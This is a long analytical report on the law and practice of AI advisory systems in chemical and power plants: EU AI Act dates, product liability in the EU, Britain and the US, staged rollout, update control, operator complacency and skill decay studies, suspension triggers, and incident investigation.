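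These conditions for oversight resemble the earlier test of whether each duty holder has information, authority, time and resources, except that Article 26 does not mention time. A company could assign a trained and authorised operator who has only two minutes to deal with fifty alarms. It would be hard to call that oversight effective, so Article 14 may implicitly require enough time, but the wording is open to dispute.

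A plant company can also become the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary language-model assistant so that it becomes a high-risk safety component. Under the July amendment, the original supplier must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so plant companies should check for this restriction before they buy. Breaches of the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which now include this duty on suppliers, can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

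None of the high-risk duties applied in December 2026:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy and most of the prohibited practices |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed areas, such as electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk safety components of regulated products |

The European Union postponed the last two dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened the rule on AI literacy, which applies to every company that uses AI. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the system, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The law already prohibits software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that monitors its operators with wearables would have to rely on that exception if the software infers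 emotions.

A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of an AI system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A power company could therefore buy a new advisory system in 2029 that lawfully meets none of these rules. The company can avoid this by writing the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which cover the system's design, into its contract. A chemical company can do the same, even though the Act may never require it to.

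### Product liability after 9 December 2026

Unlike the AI Act, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation, through the national laws that implement it. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

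Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems, whose status the old rules left open, among the products the new EU directive covers. A supplier could still argue that bad advice is only information, and the directive does exclude information as such. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a health column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours did not make a newspaper a defective product. However, an advisory system calculates its recommendation from the plant's own readings, so the defect lies in the software, and the supplier's argument is probably weak.

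Only natural persons can claim under the directive. An injured field operator or neighbour could sue the supplier, but the plant company would need a contract term to recover the cost of its tank.

A neighbour has little chance of proving how a neural network went wrong, so the directive eases the burden of proof in two steps. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the wrong valve diagnosis, the evidence could include the test report in which somebody logged the error as minor.

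The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations, although the supplier can rebut the presumption:

- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements that exist to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

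The last rule can also establish that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant has difficulty proving causation and a causal link is likely. A model's complexity therefore protects its supplier less than it used to. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the second situation will probably help more people injured at power stations than at chemical plants, because an AI advisory system at a chemical plant may not be subject to any mandatory AI requirements.

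The supplier can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. It cannot rely on a clause in its contract with the plant company that describes all output as advisory. An operator's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes to a neighbour, although the supplier may be able to recover part of the money from the plant company. The court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

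### Liability in Britain and the United States

Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the older European directive. The Act covers "goods", and the courts have not settled whether this includes software that a company downloads or uses online. The Law Commission began a review of the Act in 2025. A claimant can get documents through the ordinary court process but cannot rely on a presumption of defect, and may have to prove that the supplier was negligent.

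An injured British worker has a better claim against the employer. Since 2013 the worker has usually had to prove negligence, not just a breach of safety regulations. However, a 1969 Act makes employers liable for injuries caused by defective equipment they provide, even if the manufacturer was at fault. Whether an AI adviser counts as equipment is again uncertain.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Injured employees generally receive workers' compensation without proving fault but cannot sue their employer, so the supplier is the obvious party to sue. Courts disagree about when software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became critically ill. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical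 tools, and the court suggested that software might belong with the charts. An AI adviser that gives a flow of 5.6 for a specific tank seems closer to a chart than to the guide.

US claimants can usually obtain the supplier's internal documents before trial, so they already have much of what the new European disclosure rule provides. But the supplier may argue that the plant company was an expert user that knew the risks, and in many states a jury can divide the blame between them. These make the result harder to predict than under the European directive.

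### What regulators have said about AI

HSE's published approach to AI is to apply existing law, mainly the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It expects companies to assess the risks wherever AI affects health and safety, and to reduce them, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. This approach covers AI advisory systems without new rules, but it gives inspectors no figure for acceptable error, so much depends on how well a company can defend the limit it sets. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, though an investigator could still ask why a company had ignored it.

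Nuclear regulators have gone into more detail. In September 2024 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to judge a system by the consequences of its failure as well as by its autonomy. An advisory system has little autonomy but still needs close scrutiny if a wrong recommendation could damage the reactor. The paper also covers human factors, the design of the surrounding system, lifetime maintenance and the safety case. It sets out principles but creates no new legal requirements.

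The following month, a study for the NRC compared the agency's existing guidance with possible uses of AI. It found gaps in areas such as training, periodic testing and rules that implicitly assume a person will take an action. For an AI system that only advises, the last gap matters less than the first two, because an operator still acts.

Nuclear companies need permission for many changes. Each British site licence contains conditions on modifications, and ONR can require its agreement before a company proceeds. In the United States, a company can change its plant without NRC approval only if the change passes a set of tests. One test is that the change must not more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. A company with no reliable estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice would struggle to show this.

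### The same mistake in two plants

Suppose the nitrogen supply to a methanol tank fails at a chemical works, the AI adviser diagnoses a valve fault, and the operator follows its advice. The tank collapses, and the escaping methanol burns a field operator and a neighbour. Suppose also that a pump feeding water to the boiler stops at a gas-fired power station. The AI adviser there diagnoses a faulty level sensor, the operator keeps the unit running, and a boiler tube bursts and injures a worker. Both AI systems went on the market after 9 December 2026.

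| | Chemical works | Gas-fired power station |
|---|---|---|
| EU: safety | The company must prove that it took all necessary measures under Seveso III | Usually only the general duty to protect workers, unless the site stores enough dangerous substances |
| EU: AI Act | AI literacy, and possibly product rules from August 2028 | AI literacy, and possibly the full high-risk duties from December 2027 |
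| EU: compensation | The supplier owes it to both victims if the software was defective | The supplier owes it to the worker on the same condition |
| Britain: safety | COMAH and the 1974 Act | The 1974 Act, and COMAH only above its thresholds |
| Britain: compensation | The company if negligent; the supplier if negligent, or if software counts as goods | The same |
| US: safety | OSHA's process safety rule, where it covers the process | OSHA's general duty and its standard for power generation |
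| US: compensation | Workers' compensation for the field operator; both victims can try to sue the supplier, and the neighbour can also sue the company | Workers' compensation, and a possible claim against the supplier |

The table assumes that the chemical works exceeds the Seveso and COMAH thresholds. The US process safety rule generally exempts gas that a power station burns as fuel, so it does not usually cover the station.

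The company has the heaviest duty in every row on safety. At the chemical works, an inspector would probably ask whether the company knew that the software could misdiagnose a failed supply as a faulty valve, and why the company let it run during an alarm flood. At the power station, the supplier could also face questions under the AI Act, such as whether the design let the operator interpret and disregard the advice.

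The law requires much less of individual operators. A British worker must take reasonable care for the safety of others, and a prosecutor could in principle charge an operator who ignored an obvious reading that contradicted the system's advice. In the US, OSHA cannot fine employees. In most claims for compensation, the victim would sue a company rather than the operator, whatever an inquiry decides about moral blame.

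If the second plant were nuclear and released radiation, different liability rules would apply. Under the Paris Convention, which most western European countries with nuclear plants have joined, and Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, victims claim from the company that runs the plant, regardless of fault. Under these rules, the company can generally recover the money from the supplier only if somebody caused the damage intentionally or the contract expressly allows it, so it has to negotiate that term before it installs the adviser. The product liability directive does not apply to nuclear damage that such conventions cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act leaves a supplier liable in principle, but the plant's insurance and an industry fund pay.

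## Introducing, supervising and withdrawing the system

Once the adviser has passed its tests and every duty has a named holder, the plant company still has to install it on a working console. After that, the supplier updates the software, the equipment ages and operators get used to having advice, so the original test results gradually stop applying to the system in use.

### Switching the advice on in stages

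Introducing an AI adviser begins with management of change, the plant's formal review of alterations. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, the review should ensure that a change doesn't introduce new hazards or unknowingly make existing ones worse. OSHA's process safety rule requires the review to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time period, and who must authorise it. The adviser's safety case covers most of the first two. The procedures take more thought, because they must cover what operators should do when the advice contradicts the written steps or the screen shows no advice. The company must also train the affected workers before it switches the system on.

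Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, recommends starting with a limited pilot that has a clearly defined task and an accountable owner, and expanding only after the team has evaluated it. For the nitrogen adviser, the stages might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Stage | What operators see | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Nothing | An accepted safety case, a trial with seeded errors, and successful drills without the AI |
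| Hidden running | Nothing, because the advice goes to a log | Three months with few false alarms and an explanation for every disagreement with the operators |
| Limited use | Advice on one tank, on day shifts, never in an alarm flood | Six months without dangerous advice, and operators who still catch seeded errors |
| Full use | Advice in all the conditions that the safety case covers | Regular checks for as long as the system runs |

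Hidden running, the shadow deployment described earlier, shows how the software handles live data but not how people will use it. Its most useful output is the list of disagreements between the software and the operators. If the software identified the valve as the cause while the operator started the backup supply, an engineer has to find out which was right. Somebody has to read the log every day, because an unread correct warning would be hard to justify after an accident. The engineer should telephone the control room about any live hazard and record the call.

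Limited use can reveal practical problems, such as advice that operators misread, but upsets are too rare to establish an error rate. With five upsets in six months, a system with a 10% error rate would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of giving the right advice every time. If the company later wants advice on start-up or on another tank, it should begin again with the review.

### Why an update is a new change

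OSHA's rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a pump of the same specification. A retrained model should not qualify, though a supplier might say it does because the screen looks the same. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* points out that any update to a model's parameters produces what is functionally a new model, even if the version number stays the same. The article concerns laboratories, and OSHA's rule does not mention software, but the same reasoning applies to a plant.

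An update can make an advisory system more accurate overall and still add new errors. Suppose the old version was wrong in 9 of 150 test upsets, and the update corrects 7 of these errors but introduces 3 others. The new version is wrong in only 5, but operators have learned where the old version fails, and nobody has warned them about the 3 new cases. Engineers should therefore run both versions on the same upsets, review every difference, and run the new version for a few weeks with its output hidden from operators.

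CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, which is hard to reconcile with reviewing every update. A company can collect the data continuously but install new versions only once or twice a year, apart from urgent corrections.

The plant can also change while the software stays the same. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts a new value for a process variable, a new procedure and some staffing changes as changes. If the company raises the normal pressure in the methanol tank, the adviser's tables may no longer fit the plant. Every change form should therefore include a question about whether the adviser depends on the item being changed. This applies to a cut in the night crew too, because a smaller crew has less time for checking.

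Filling in forms will not reveal that a valve is slowly wearing out. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety — Manage The Only Constant* (2024) calls this creeping change, as opposed to deliberate change. To detect creeping change, the company has to monitor the system in use.

### What the indicators can hide

Five indicators are cheap to collect, but each can look healthy while the system is getting worse:

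| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Advice that operators find wrong or unhelpful | A fall may mean better advice or less checking |
| Acceptance of advice later found wrong | Mistakes that got past the operator | Errors that did no harm, so nobody looked for them |
| Time to accept | Approval too fast for any check | Operators who open the right page without taking it in |
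| Alerts per shift | A flood of false alarms | A fall may mean a dead sensor or a less sensitive setting |
| Drift in inputs | Readings unlike those in the tests | Normal readings whose relationship has changed |

The last row matters for a worn valve, which may deliver less gas at the same opening than it did a year ago, even while the valve opening and the nitrogen flow each stay within their usual range. Engineers should therefore track the flow at a given opening as well as the two separate readings. CISA also suggests statistical checks for unusual values in the AI's output.

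The override rate is the easiest indicator to misread. It is

O = w × c + (1 − w) × r

where w is the share of advice that is wrong, c is the share of wrong advice that operators reject, and r is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose the rate falls from 16% to 11.2% in a year. These invented figures give two explanations:

| | Last year | Better advice | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
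| Advice that is wrong | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Override rate | 16% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all advice | 3% | 0.6% | 6% |

The override rate is identical in the last two columns, but operators follow ten times as much wrong advice in one as in the other. Seeded errors in the training simulator can distinguish the two cases. Thirty operators who each face two seeded errors a year should reject about 42 of the 60 if their checking has not changed, and about 24 if it has declined. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Operators are probably more alert in a simulator than on a night shift, so the change in the rejection rate from year to year is more informative than the rate itself.

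The company should not put deliberately wrong advice on the working console, where somebody could act on it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting the computer.

An experiment shows why logs of what operators looked at cannot replace seeded errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Three groups of 14 had software that diagnosed faults, and a fourth group worked without help. One version of the software gave only the diagnosis, another also recommended actions, and a third carried them out once the student approved. The researchers warned the students to check each diagnosis, and the software was right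 18 times in a row before it made a mistake.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The 43% rate is close to the half assumed in the earlier break-even calculation, but 42 students facing one error each cannot give a precise figure for experienced operators.

Of the 18 students who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it, but had not done so during the earlier, correct diagnoses. A company that monitored page views and reading times in normal use could not have identified the students who would later miss the error.

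### Does having advice erode skill?

Even an advisory system that is always right could leave operators less able to cope without it. In a classic argument about automation in the process industries, the psychologist Bainbridge said that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But manual skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only watched the controls for years may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults also fades unless operators use it and see the results. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors will not have done.

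An operator who takes over also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. She concludes that the most reliable automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She applies the argument to advice too, because an operator who follows instructions gets no practice in working out what to do.

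The experiments partly support this argument. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students worked by hand for 40 minutes, then for two hours with or without an aid, and then by hand again. Their diagnoses did not become less accurate. The only sign of lost skill was how long oxygen stayed outside its limits. On this measure, the groups that had carried out the actions themselves improved with practice, while the group whose software had acted for them got slightly worse. An advisory system leaves the action to the operator, so this result is mildly reassuring, but two hours with an aid can show little about the effects of using one for several years.

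*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close. For the rest, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts and handled the rest correctly. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer than the other students to resolve the missed conflicts, but resolved about as many. The delay more likely reflects inattention than lost skill, because the students had used the software for at most 90 minutes. The study had no group without automation, so it cannot show whether highlighting alone also slowed people down.

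Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a similar trade-off. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved, but people did worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the ranking method behind that analysis can support such conclusions.

The best evidence about longer use comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' performance without AI after they had become used to it. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, the figure for procedures done without AI was 22.4%. The study was not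 randomised, so different patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall. Even so, the result gives a plant company good reason to measure its operators' unaided performance before it introduces an adviser, because it cannot obtain that baseline afterwards.

### Keeping operators in practice

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that the accident report on Air France Flight 447 listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Aviation guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly fly by hand. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Some operators would welcome this. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.

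Scheduled work without advice maintains operators' everyday skill of adjusting a valve by hand, but not the rarer skill of diagnosing a fault. Suppose a plant with 30 operators and ten upsets a year hides the advice one week in four. Only two or three upsets a year will fall in those weeks, so each operator will diagnose one without help about once in 12 years.

Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the advice has the same limitation. Each operator would face the question in a real upset only about once every three years, and might then answer it without thinking. Bainbridge says that people can similarly write readings in a log without noticing what they are. The method is better suited to frequent, unhurried advice, such as when to service a pump.

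Simulator drills are therefore the main remedy, because the company can stage as many upsets as it likes. Bainbridge thinks that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. CISA suggests that people practise checking the AI's output against independent evidence, such as vibration readings or what they can see and hear themselves.

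Operators should practise individually as well as in crews. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice helps considerably to maintain a team's performance after a period in which skills go unused, but a little team practice does not do the same for individuals.

There is less guidance on how often to practise. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, observe that researchers have studied how to teach skills much more than how to preserve them. According to the meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), how fast a skill fades may depend on the type and complexity of the task and on chances to perform it between practice sessions. A company can find its own interval by drilling some operators without the system's advice after three months and others after six, then comparing their results with those from before the system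 was introduced.

### Suspending the advice and going back to procedures

CISA gives no figures for the thresholds at which a plant should return to its non-AI tools. The company should set them before full use begins, because production targets and the money already spent will make a suspension harder to order later. For the nitrogen adviser, they might be:

| Trigger | Limit | What stops |
|---|---|---|
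| A sensor that the adviser reads is faulty or under repair | At once | Advice that uses the sensor |
| Wrong advice in a real upset | One case in the last ten upsets | All advice on that kind of fault |
| False alarms | More than five a week for two weeks | Alerts, until engineers find the cause |
| Nitrogen flow at a given valve opening | More than 10% from the tested value | Recommended flows |
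| Seeded errors in drills | Operators follow more than half | All advice, until retraining or redesign |

The limit of one wrong recommendation in ten upsets will sometimes suspend a good adviser. If 2% of the advice is wrong, this will happen in about 18% of ten-upset periods (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If 12% is wrong, slightly above the earlier break-even point, the limit will suspend the adviser in about 72%. A looser limit would cause fewer unnecessary suspensions but would more often leave a harmful adviser running. An unnecessary suspension also does little harm, because a plant with ten upsets a year will usually have none during a two-week suspension.

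Suspending the advice should be easier than restoring it. Any operator should be able to hide it on their own screen. The process engineer, or the shift supervisor at night, already has standing authority to suspend it for everyone. Only the site manager should be able to restore it, after the engineer has explained the problem and repeated the relevant tests. The company should not count suspensions against the person who ordered them.

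Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously instead of deteriorating gradually, and the screen should likewise state "Advice suspended: use written procedures" instead of going blank. The alarm list and ordinary trends must stay visible. If the suspension comes during an upset, the supervisor and operator should go through these steps:

1. List every valve that the operator has put in manual because of the advice, with its current setting.
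2. Check the tank pressure and supply pressure on the ordinary displays.
3. Find the matching step in the written procedure and continue from there.
4. Call a second operator, or slow the process, if there is not enough time to do this safely.

The list of valves comes first because the adviser will no longer indicate when to reduce a flow left at 5.6. CISA recommends including such ways of bypassing the AI in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures. The company should practise the changeover in drills.

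Permanent withdrawal is also a change that needs a review. By then, some operators may never have worked without the system's advice, so they should pass unaided drills before the company removes it. If the advice is dangerous enough to stop at once, an extra person at the console can support them until they pass.

### Investigating an incident

OSHA's rule requires an investigation of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The investigation must begin within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process. A company may therefore have to investigate when an operator follows wrong advice from the system, even if an automatic shutdown prevents a serious release. The company should immediately preserve the system's logs and the exact software version, and the team should include someone who understands the model and is independent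 of the supplier.

Investigators first have to reconstruct what the operator saw. Air France Flight 447 shows how difficult this can be. Its flight director, which did not use AI, displayed bars that showed the pilots how to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared, and at times they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The French investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the bars might have led the crew to believe their mistaken inputs were right. But the flight recorder had not stored the position of the bars, and the BEA recommended that recorders do so in future. A plant with the full incident record described earlier can replay the screen second by second.

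The next step is to ask whether another competent person would have done the same. Safety researchers call this the substitution test. The BEA looked at other flights that had lost their airspeed readings. Those crews had rarely followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed either, but they kept control of their aircraft. The comparison suggests a general weakness in training, though it does not explain the prolonged climb that led to the stall. The comparison is also fair only if the other crews saw similar commands on their displays.

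A plant company might ask ten operators from another site, who do not know what happened, to handle the same upset in the simulator. If seven follow the wrong diagnosis, disciplining the original operator would leave the cause in place. If none do, up to about 26% of operators might still have followed it, so the investigators should look for differences in fatigue, training or experience before they consider blame. The test can also lead investigators to excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. That may be fair to the individual, but the company still has to correct it.

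Investigators depend on people to report mistakes that did no harm. An operator who corrected a wrong setting after 30 seconds may be the only person who knows that the advice was misleading. Many companies encourage such reports through a "just culture" policy. EU aviation law defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. When the advice comes from an AI system, the policy should give equal protection to operators who honestly report following wrong advice and those who honestly report rejecting right advice.

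Sidney Dekker, who writes about safety and accident investigation, argues that such policies cannot rely on a clear line between honest mistakes and negligence. People draw that line after the event, when they know the outcome, so it matters who draws it. In a plant, it is usually the managers, who also bought the adviser and decided how many people would be on shift. If an operator accepted advice without checking it during an alarm flood, a manager could call that negligence and avoid questions about staffing.

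Defenders of just culture reply that some line is necessary, because workers will not respect a policy that protects recklessness. They have a point, but management need not make the decision alone. The company could give it to a panel that includes an operators' representative and an outsider, and excludes anyone who chose the adviser or set the staffing. Management would probably still appoint the panel, and no company policy can bind a prosecutor, so an operator who reports a mistake would still take some risk.
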